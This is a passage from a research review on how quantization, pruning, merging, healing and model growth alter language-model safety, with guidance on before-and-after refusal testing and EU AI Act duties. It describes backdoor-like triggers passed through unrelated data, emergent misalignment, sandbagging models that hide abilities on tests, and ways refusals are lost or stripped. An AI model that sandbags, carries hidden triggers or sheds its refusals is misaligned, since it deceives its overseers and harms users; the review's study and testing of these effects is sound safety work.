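Each of these papers proposes a new fingerprint, so their results for rival methods deserve caution. IF survived in *DNF*, but *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging rapidly erased a version of it, while *KinGuard*'s own fingerprint stayed near 100%. The two papers merged different models, which may explain the conflict. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that whether several older fingerprints survived depended on both the model family and the merging method.

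### Broad traits

Emergent misalignment is a broader habit than a backdoor or fingerprint. Fine-tuning on one kind of harmful example, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B either with models that had learned risky financial advice and were also broadly misaligned, or with models that had learned a harmless task.

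The table gives the share of broad misalignment that remained. The baseline is the weighted average of the two sources when the partner was misaligned, and the original misaligned model when the partner was harmless.

| Partner's share | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
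| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

Almost no broad misalignment remained after an equal merge with a harmless partner, although half would have remained if it had faded in proportion to the mixing weight. More of the narrow harm survived. When the harmless partner made up 40% of the Qwen merge, the rate of harmful answers to medical questions was 37% of its original level, compared with 10% for broad misalignment. More of the narrow harm than the broad misalignment survived by a statistically clear margin in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the reverse never happened. A developer who merged a suspect model and tested it only with general questions could therefore miss the remaining harm.

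Zhou and Rodolà also pruned the weight changes that fine-tuning had made. Keeping the largest quarter preserved 74% of Qwen's broad misalignment and 86% of its narrow harm, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. Ordinary magnitude pruning might remove these large changes, because it ranks weights by their final size, and a large change can leave a weight close to zero. All the experiments merged or pruned only the matrices that LoRA adds, so merging complete models might give different results.

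Merging also failed to produce an ability that neither source model had. A model trained on two tasks together extracted a secret word from another model's internal state 23.7% of the time. When two models were trained on one task each and then merged, the result never exceeded 12.6%. A safety habit that arises only from training on several goals together might be just as hard to produce by merging, but this study didn't test that.

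Emergent misalignment may be unusually fragile, which limits what it can show about other traits. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on minor features of the data, and that an apparently instant cure came mostly from differences in response length. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that pruning selected weights before harmful fine-tuning reduced the broad misalignment that followed, even when the weights were chosen using tests on a different subject. Pruning random weights had no such effect.

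### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a stranger way for a trait to spread, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too, but only if it had started from the same base model as the teacher.

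Their theory explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ. The student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs on some set of prompts. Let *J* describe how the outputs on those prompts respond to each weight. With squared error as the training loss and a step size η, the student's step *s* satisfies

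$$s = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad s \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the prompts are about. The argument does not apply if the two models start from unrelated weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later ran thousands of trials with small Pythia models and found weaker transfer when teacher and student did not begin as the same model. When they began as the same model, 97% of students came to prefer the teacher's animal more than any control student did, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, only 19% did so, by a median of 0.8 points.

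More complex habits can also be passed on this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student with the same base model only on the teacher's number sequences, which never included the trigger. The student still answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of those with men's names. This differs from the earlier findings on rare triggers, possibly because the teacher and student shared a base model.

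Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the hidden instruction placed before the user's message. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers under the instruction used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports Nief and colleagues' finding on LoRA and suggests that the student learns something close to a steering vector.

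### Could healing bring a trait back?

Developers often "heal" a pruned model, or retrain it to recover lost performance, on its parent's outputs. *ReCal* (2026), for example, first trains pruned models on text from the unpruned parent, then uses on-policy distillation, in which the pruned model writes text and the parent scores it. A trait that pruning removed might return during healing, even if the healing data contains no mention of it. This is an inference, since a non-exhaustive search found no direct test.

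Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in favour of survival in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained aligned student models on harmless prompts, using a misaligned teacher with the same base model, and removed any misaligned answers from the teacher's text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The table shows the students' rates.

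| What the student learned from | Varied prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Its own text, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The varied prompts included requests for advice, so the maths column is the better test of unrelated data. Transfer there was much weaker but still well above the original rate. The process worked more completely in reverse, with aligned teachers bringing misaligned students almost back to the original model's level without any safety-specific data. Healing could therefore restore a parent's good habits as well as its faults.

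There are also reasons to expect healing to restore less. The theory of subliminal learning doesn't cover a pruned student. Plain pruning leaves the surviving weights identical to the parent's, so the difference between the two models, Δ, lies entirely in the removed weights, which healing can't restore. The student's training step *s* changes only the surviving weights, so *s* · Δ is zero, and the theory doesn't predict whether the step would strengthen or weaken the trait. The Qwen model that Dhoka and colleagues healed on its parent's answers, without safety examples, still refused far fewer unsafe prompts than its parent. That healing used only text, so richer supervision might have done more.

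Partial recovery of a trait seems plausible, especially if healing uses the parent's full probabilities on varied prompts. Using a different teacher could prevent this. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a model to stop showing an unwanted ability, damaged a copy of it with random noise, and trained the copy on the first model's outputs. The copy regained the wanted behaviour, and the unwanted ability became much harder to restore.

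### Noise that reveals hidden ability

Changing a network's weights can also reveal an ability that the original network was hiding. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that adding random noise to the weights should only worsen an honest model's performance, but might disrupt sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) before it destroys the hidden ability.

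The researchers added noise at 100 increasing strengths, repeated this five times and recorded the best score. The improvement ratio is the best score divided by the score without noise, so 1 means no improvement.

| Model and test | Reason for low score | Ratio, normal | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Told to answer wrongly | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Told to answer wrongly | 1.07 | 1.18 |
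| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Trained to need a password | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B, maths | Trained to need a password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, maths | Read that a high score would prevent its release | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence of recovered ability than they appear. A model told to answer wrongly can score far below chance, so noise that only made it guess would still multiply its score. The maths results are stronger evidence because a guess is rarely right. Mistral Large is the most interesting case because noise recovered its full performance even though nobody had told it to do badly.

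Pruning and quantization also disturb weights, though not at random, so they might interrupt sandbagging. That is untested here, but if a modified model scored well above its parent on a test of dangerous abilities, that would be a reason to re-examine the parent.

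## Can quality scores or internal measurements stand in for safety tests?

Quality scores and internal measurements can't stand in for safety tests, because both can stay steady while a model's refusal rate falls sharply. In one audit of quantized models, nine versions kept or improved their quality score while their refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The refusal direction, which is the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing, hardly moved, even in the version that lost the most refusals.

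Developers often check a compressed model's quality first and test its safety only if quality has dropped. This saves work, because quality tests are mostly automatic, while safety tests need harmful prompts and careful grading. The shortcut is reliable only if anything that damages refusal also damages quality. Most of the evidence on whether this is true comes from quantization.

### What rounding does to a network

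Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which can change a neuron's output for some inputs and not others. A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values, but a 4-bit weight can take only 16. If those 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, weights of 0.34 and 0.26 both become 0.3. Suppose a neuron multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results. If both inputs are 1, it outputs 0.60 before and after rounding. If the inputs are 1 and −1, rounding changes the output from 0.08 to 0.

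The simplest quantization method rounds every weight to the nearest allowed value. AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, use sample text to choose values that keep the network's calculations close to the original. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that this goal takes no account of behaviour, so it does nothing specific to protect refusal. GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, comes in versions from about 2 to 8 bits per weight. These labels are approximate, and Ferrara measured a "4-bit" GGUF version of Qwen3.6-27B at 5.2 bits per weight.

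### The June 2026 audit

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, used 51 combinations of model and precision to test whether quality scores can stand in for safety tests. The six models had up to about 7 billion parameters, and each was tested in a baseline version and several compressed ones. The main quality score, BERTScore, measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning. The safety tests covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, common falsehoods and social bias.

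Kadadekar labelled a version a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than two points while its refusal rate fell by at least ten. Nine versions met this definition. These two had the largest and one of the smallest falls in refusal:

| Version | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |

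Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ versions, although the audit included only 11 of these. A quality check would have caught some of the other AWQ and GPTQ versions, such as those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lost quality as well as refusals.

An eight-point gain from rounding is odd and suggests that BERTScore picked up something other than ability, perhaps a change in style. The refusal figures also depend on how refusals are counted. When a language model judged the answers, no GPTQ version changed by more than 51 points, so the 68-point fall shrinks to 51 or less. One of the nine would no longer reach the ten-point threshold, because the judge found no change above eight points at that version's level of precision. Kadadekar reports that a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed none of the classifications, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of that one. The largest falls are still so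 big that a quality check should not miss them.

A developer can also miss a safety change by choosing the wrong quality score. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, rounded Qwen3-4B to 4 bits and tested it on 300 prompts per benchmark. Its score for following explicit instructions fell by one point, but its success on everyday chat requests fell by 8.3 points, and it went along with requests to deceive 11 points more often.

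A fall in quality is not a reliable sign of lost refusals either. In Ferrara's tests, the one-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B lost over seven points on a general-knowledge test but kept its refusals.

### Why the link changes sign

Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures within each model. For every pair, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. For BERTScore and refusal, it was positive in three models and negative in the other three.

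The signs of these correlations are uncertain because each correlation rests on a handful of versions. If quality and refusal were unrelated, each sign would be as random as a coin toss, and all six would match only once in 32 tries on average. Mixed signs are therefore likely by chance, and they don't prove that the link runs in opposite directions in different models. But quality scores could stand in for safety tests only if they had a strong link to refusal, in the same direction in every model, and the audit found no such link.

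A likely explanation is that quality depends mostly on the size of the rounding error, while refusal also depends on its direction. Let *E* be the error that rounding adds to the weights, and *a* a factor that scales it up or down. Training has already brought the prediction loss close to a minimum, so a small step in almost any direction raises it. Refusal is not at a minimum or maximum, so it can move either way:

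$$\Delta\text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}a^2\, E^{\top} H E, \qquad \Delta\text{refusal} \approx a\,(g \cdot E)$$

Here *H* describes how sharply the loss curves, and *g* describes how refusal responds to each weight. Reversing the sign of the error reverses the change in refusal but leaves the change in loss the same. Halving the error halves the change in refusal but cuts the change in loss to a quarter.

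*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that simple 4-bit rounding lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts by 10.3 points. Adding half the rounding error produced more than half of that drop (5.8 points) but only about an eighth of the damage to text prediction, damage that a quality check would probably miss. Reversing the error raised compliance by an estimated 3.7 points, though that result alone could be due to chance. Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero.

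The rounded model also refused harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks 5.7 points more often, so its lower compliance wasn't a real gain in safety. By contrast, when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 6.2 points more often than the original model.

Two audits of the same model can disagree because each compressed version has its own rounding error. Kadadekar found that AWQ cut refusals in Llama-3.2-3B by 23 points, while Kaya's AWQ version of that model showed no clear change. The two studies also used different prompts and software. Q4_K_M, a common GGUF version of roughly 4 to 5 bits, caused little change in refusals in both studies.

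Pooling the results of several models can hide all this. In this invented example, refusal falls by ten or twenty points in each model:

| Version | Model A: quality / refusal | Model B: quality / refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 60 / 60 | 86 / 90 |
| 8-bit | 58 / 50 | 88 / 85 |
| 4-bit | 56 / 40 | 90 / 80 |

Quality and refusal have a correlation of 0.94 across all six versions, mostly because Model B scores higher than Model A on both measures. Within Model B, refusal falls as quality rises, so a developer who relied on the pooled correlation would wrongly infer from a rising quality score that refusal had risen too.

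### A steady score can hide changed answers

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) defines "flips" as answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right after compression. Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

Suppose a parent model answers 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. After compression, it gets six of those 60 wrong. It also changes its answers to 12 of the 40 questions it had missed, and five of the new answers happen to be correct. The score falls by one point, to 59, but 11 answers have switched between right and wrong, and another seven have changed from one wrong option to another.

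Gains nearly balance losses even though a question has more wrong options than right ones. Dutta and colleagues found that models are less confident in their wrong answers, which may help explain this. In Llama-2-70B, the average gap in probability between the best and second-best options was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

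Average safety scores can also stay steady while individual answers flip. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found the clearest case in multi-turn conversations, where 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the average. Answers flipped most often where the original model was uncertain. The changes also affected groups differently. On one test, compressed versions of Qwen2.5-14B gave 10.3% fewer biased answers about short people and 7% more about men.

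However, flips alone don't show that a model has become less safe. Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the harmfulness label on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful answers changed by at most about one percentage point. Many of those prompts were borderline, so a tiny disturbance could change the label in either direction. A developer needs to know how many answers changed and whether more of them moved towards harm than away from it.

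The number of changes is fairly easy to estimate without grading any answers. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, used total variation, which measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p_v - q_v|$$

where *p*ᵥ and *q*ᵥ are the probabilities that the parent and modified model give to token *v*. If the parent gives "Sorry" 0.60 and "Sure" 0.40, and the modified model gives them 0.45 and 0.55, the total variation is 0.15 and the top choice has changed. Felicio averaged this over many tokens in 802 altered copies of 19 models. The average was close to the share of tokens whose top choice changed, with a typical ratio of 1.05. An average of 0.04 therefore means that about 4% of top choices differ.

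KL divergence was less reliable than total variation for comparing results across models and texts, although compression reports give it more often. It favoured the version that changed more decisions in 11% of such comparisons, while total variation did so in 1%. Neither measure accounts for what a change means. Replacing "big" with "large" counts as much as replacing "Sorry" with "Sure", and an average over ordinary text includes few refusals.

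### A refusal direction can persist without producing refusals

Internal measurements can also miss the damage. Kadadekar compared the refusal direction, which researchers find by contrasting a model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests, before and after quantization with AWQ and GPTQ. The cosine similarity between the original and quantized models' directions stayed above 0.97 in every version, including the one whose refusal rate fell by 68 points.

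Three other internal measurements also failed to separate the dangerous versions from the rest. One showed that neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true in versions that kept refusing. With only 11 compressed versions, these tests could have missed a modest difference, but a measurement would need to show a large difference to be useful for screening.

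A steady direction is compatible with lost refusals because it leaves out where the states lie along it. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request scores above 7 along the direction. Harmful requests average 10 and harmless ones 2. If rounding lowers every score by 4, the averages become 6 and −2, and the typical harmful request no longer triggers a refusal. Yet the calculated direction is exactly the same, because adding one vector *c* to both averages cancels out:

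$$(\mu_{\text{harmful}} + c) - (\mu_{\text{harmless}} + c) = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on vector length, so the two averages could move closer together without changing it. The scores could also stay the same while later layers respond to them less. The audit doesn't establish which of these happened.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) models the effect of noise on refusals much as Ferrara did for stereotypes, with decisions near the threshold changing first. A model whose refusals all clear it narrowly could therefore lose many at once.

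Kaya found that position along the direction didn't reliably predict behaviour either, though it should work better than the direction's angle. In Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit rounding moved the state away from refusal by 0.80 units, and harmful continuations increased. One version with random noise moved the state by 0.66 units, but harmful continuations didn't increase. On jailbreak prompts, where the model wrote its own opening, the 4-bit version's state moved by 1.42 units, but its behaviour didn't clearly change.

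Probe accuracy is also an unreliable guide to whether a model will refuse. In looped models run for fewer loops, Azizi and colleagues could still read harmfulness from internal states that no longer led to refusal. Quantization has reduced refusals in other models, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that quantizing Qwen2.5-7B changed the scores of existing probes by less than half a point. A small amount of refusal training lowered those scores by 8.1 points.

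### A screen based on refusal wording

Kadadekar did find a warning sign in the text. Versions that refused less also worded their remaining refusals less consistently. The proposed screen, called the Refusal Template Stability Index, combines changes in four features: the share of refusals that use the commonest opening, the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals, how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings, and the average length of a refusal. It scales each change to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted sum:

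$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\, \phi_i$$

where φᵢ is the scaled change in feature *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight. In the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the commonest opening fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew by about 68 tokens. Its index was 0.43. With a cutoff of 0.10, the screen flagged all nine hidden dangers and one near miss, and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions.

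The screen's main weakness is that Kadadekar fitted and tested it on the same 45 versions. Kadadekar set the weights by how closely each feature tracked lost refusals in those versions, and chose the cutoff from the same data. Kadadekar also recalculated the weights 45 times, leaving out one version each time, and the screen still caught all ten. But the choice of features and the cutoff stayed fixed, and the remaining data always included other versions of the same model. Even without these problems, ten catches out of ten are compatible with a true catch rate as low as 72%.

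Another practical problem is that the screen requires the model's answers to harmful requests, and a developer who has those answers can count the refusals directly. Flagging every version whose refusal rate fell by at least ten points would catch all ten cases by definition. The wording might still be useful as an extra warning when the count is in doubt.

### What carries over to pruning, merging and growth

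The case against relying on quality scores also applies to pruning. Von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much ability and how much safety compressed models kept. When Dutta and colleagues removed the last layers of Llama-2-13B or pruned its weights with Wanda, flips rose steadily from the start, while accuracy barely changed at first. The link Felicio found between total variation and changed decisions also held for pruning and layer removal.

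The steady refusal direction does not carry over. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured cosine similarities of at least 0.99 after quantization but only 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning half the weights. They argue that this rotation explains why pruned models are less safe. Their own results for Llama-2-7B make that doubtful:

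| Pruning method | Cosine similarity | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16% |
| Magnitude | 0.34 | 60% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.35 | 17% |

The direction changed almost equally under both methods, but only magnitude pruning greatly reduced refusal. Part of the apparent rotation may come from the comparison, since the best direction in the pruned models came from a different token and sometimes a different layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) likewise concludes that a change in a model's internal representation doesn't by itself mean an old probe has stopped working.

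The same experiment gives some support for putting harmful requests in the calibration text. Calibrating Wanda on harmful requests paired with refusals, rather than on everyday instructions, reduced the share of requests on which jailbreak suffixes worked from 24% to 13% in Llama-2 and from 13% to 4% in Llama-3. Each test used only 100 requests.

Merging differs more from quantization, because it adds changes learned in training instead of rounding errors. When the partner is an uncensored model, those changes consistently reduce refusal, so there is no reason to expect their effects to average out. The wording screen could also raise false alarms, because a merged model may still refuse but use its partner's wording. But the warning about quality scores still applies, since the Gemma merge followed instructions well but did much worse on the toxicity test.

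After exact growth, comparing the outputs of the original and enlarged models is enough, so no stand-in for safety tests is needed. Approximate growth doesn't guarantee that the outputs will match. Once training resumes, results from quantization are weak evidence about either kind of growth, because training can move the weights much further than quantization does, and in directions that depend on the training data.

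## What checks should accompany a modified model?

A developer who modifies a model should run the same prompts through the original and modified versions, then count the refusals lost and gained. If the change enlarged the model without altering its outputs, comparing output probabilities is enough until training resumes. European law rarely requires either check from someone who modifies another company's model, because that person's duties depend mainly on how much computation the change used, and pruning and merging use almost none.

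### What can go wrong after each change

| Change | What can go wrong | Test that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact growth, before more training | A software error breaks the match, or a probe reads the wrong layer | Compare next-token probabilities and probe scores with the parent's |
| Approximate growth | Borderline refusals change while average scores hold steady | Compare answers to borderline prompts with the parent's |
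| Further training, including healing | Refusal fades, or over-refusal returns | Measure both rates before, during and after training |
| Repeating layers, or running fewer loops or experts | Harmful compliance rises while ability hardly changes | Test plain and jailbreak prompts at every setting an operator can choose |
| Removing layers, neurons or weights | Refusals disappear, or broken text passes for safety | Grade refusal, harm and readability separately |
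| Merging | The merged model is less safe than any source, or keeps one source's narrow bad habit | Compare it with every source model, including on the subjects each was tuned for |
| Editing or steering | A change to one behaviour weakens refusal elsewhere | Test refusal on subjects unrelated to the edit |

Developers often combine these changes, for example by pruning a model, healing it and then quantizing it. Testing after each step shows which change caused any damage. If there is time for only one test, it should come last, on the exact version people will use. Ordinary benchmarks can't replace these tests, as the audit of quantized models showed.

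### Checking an exact enlargement

The proof covers every input, so the test only has to catch mistakes in the software. The developer gives the original and modified models the same text and compares their scores for every possible next token. The differences should be no larger than rounding error. Repeating the comparison at higher numerical precision helps distinguish rounding error from a programming mistake, because only rounding error shrinks.

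A few hundred varied inputs are usually enough to catch a mistake. If a mistake affects 1% of inputs, the chance that 500 random inputs all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Some mistakes appear only under particular conditions, so the inputs should include very long texts and, for a mixture-of-experts model, enough text to activate every expert.

The developer then converts the probes and steering vectors to fit the larger network and checks that each probe gives its old score on the same inputs. Once training resumes, the developer has to refit the probes on the new model's states and test the alarm thresholds again.

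### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

For every other change, the original and modified models need the same prompts, hidden instructions, decoding settings, length limit and judge. The judge should classify each answer as a refusal, real help, broken text or something else. The results should show refusal, over-refusal and harmful compliance together.

A repetition filter like the one used on looped models can find much of the broken text. The main comparison should leave out any prompt that either model answered with broken text, and the developer should report how many prompts were removed. If the modified model breaks down mostly on harmful requests, removing those prompts could hide lost refusals. Recalculating with broken answers counted as non-refusals shows how much the removal affects the result.

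The judge can also create a difference that isn't there. Suppose both models refuse 90% of harmful requests, but the modified model words its refusals differently. If the judge recognises 95% of the parent's refusals and only 85% of the modified model's, the measured rates are

$$0.95 \times 90\% = 85.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.85 \times 90\% = 76.5\%$$

That is a nine-point fall with no real change in behaviour. The refusal counter that missed curly apostrophes made a similar error. People should therefore label answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

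People checking the judge's labels should read the responses to every prompt on which the original and modified models received different labels, because only those prompts affect the measured change. They should also read a random sample of the rest to look for errors that the judge made on both models.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a parent refuses 95% of harmful requests and a developer wants to detect a fall to 90%. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each model answers its own random set of prompts, the number needed per model is

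$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx \frac{(0.730+0.312)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 435$$

where *p*₁ is 0.95, *p*₂ is 0.90 and *p̄* is their average. With only 100 prompts per model, a common size in the studies described earlier, the test has 80% power only for falls of about 12 or 13 points.

Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number needed, because some requests are harder to refuse than others and pairing removes that source of variation. Let *b* be the share of prompts that only the parent refuses, and *c* the share that only the modified model refuses. The fall in refusal is *b* − *c*, and the number of prompts needed is

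$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

All four rows below describe a fall from 95% to 90%:

| Refusals lost (*b*) | Refusals gained (*c*) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 6% | 1% | 218 |
| 8% | 3% | 343 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | 438 |

In the last row the two models' answers are unrelated, so pairing saves nothing. A developer can roughly estimate *b* and *c* in advance with a small trial. When answers involve random sampling, running the parent twice shows how many refusals appear or disappear by chance.

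To test the result, the developer compares the number of lost refusals *L* with the number gained *G*. With 300 prompts, 18 lost and 6 gained,

$$z = \frac{L-G}{\sqrt{L+G}} = \frac{18-6}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 2.45$$

This calculation is McNemar's test, and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so the four-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the same answers as two separate samples, with refusal rates of 95% and 91%, gives a *z* of only about 1.92, so the developer would miss the fall.

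### A small difference is not proof of safety

Finding no significant change in refusal doesn't show that refusal survived. Suppose that, in a test of 300 prompts, the modified model stops refusing five and starts refusing three others. The measured refusal rate falls by 0.7 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 2.5 points to a rise of about 1.2. A developer who had decided in advance to accept a fall of at most two points couldn't yet approve this model. With 1,200 prompts and the same proportions, the largest plausible fall would be about 1.6 points, and the model would pass.

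Changes in the refusal gap are harder to detect than changes in the refusal or over-refusal rate alone, because the sampling errors in both rates affect the gap. If the two rates are equally noisy, detecting a five-point change in the gap takes about twice as many prompts of each kind as detecting a five-point change in one rate.

Variations on one request also count for less than they seem to. Suppose a test puts 100 harmful requests into four jailbreak templates each, for 400 prompts. If results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the test is only about as informative as

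$$\frac{400}{1+(4-1)\times 0.5} = 160$$

independent prompts. Testing many categories separately creates the opposite problem. With ten independent categories and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Choosing the main measure before the test avoids this. A developer who picks the best of 20 pruned versions also needs fresh prompts for the final test, because the winner probably owes part of its score to luck.

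Some developers will see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a model that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day would help with about 100 of them. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures.

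The limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Ordinary prompts almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so even a million clean answers would be poor evidence that a merged model has no backdoor.

### Attacks, honesty and actions

Testing should start with plain harmful requests, which take the least effort to run. If the model passes, the developer should try jailbreaks that worked on the parent and also search for new ones, since an attack string tuned to the parent's weights may fail on a pruned model merely because the weights have changed. The search should allow both models the same number of attempts and include prompts that dictate the first words of the answer, because several of the changes described earlier weakened refusal mainly at the start of the answer. If the developer will publish the weights, the tests should also include removing the refusal direction and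 briefly fine-tuning the model on harmful data.

The next check is an honesty test such as MASK. Its results should include the number of questions on which the modified model no longer holds a stable view, so that readers can tell lost knowledge from lying. This check should also include questions with no clear answer, because some compressed models stopped answering "unknown".

Models that use tools need tests of their actions as well as their words. A model might refuse to explain a fraud in a chat but still send fraudulent emails as one step in a longer job. Harmless tasks of equal difficulty are an essential control, because a model that can't use tools would pass a test of harmful actions without refusing anything. Layer removal, for example, destroyed function calling in small models. Healing might restore tool use without restoring refusals, which is one reason to repeat every safety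 test afterwards.

If a modified model scores higher than its parent on a test of dangerous ability, the increase should be investigated separately, because random weight changes have exposed abilities that models were hiding.

### Who has to test under European law?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, broadly the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data among the basic duties. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

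Under guidelines the European Commission published in July (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

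A modifier who becomes a provider normally has duties only for the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, so does the modified one, and the modifier takes on the heavier duties. According to the FAQ, modifiers are expected to become providers only in exceptional cases. The FAQ also says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

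The criterion doesn't apply to companies that modify their own models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that later changes by the original provider count as part of the same model's life. If that model has systemic risk, the company's duties continue.

Companies can meet those duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Each company that follows it must write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report justifying the release of each model. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think the justification no longer holds, for instance because the model's tendencies have changed materially. If the justification no longer holds because of a deliberate change, the company must finish a full risk assessment before releasing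 the changed model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

A company that prunes its model and checks only quality may have no grounds to suspect that refusals have disappeared, so the duty to update might never apply. The Code partly addresses this by requiring each company's framework to set points at which it will run lighter tests. These points can depend on stages of development as well as on training computation. A company could therefore name every pruning, merge or enlargement as such a point, but if it relied on computation alone it would miss most of them.

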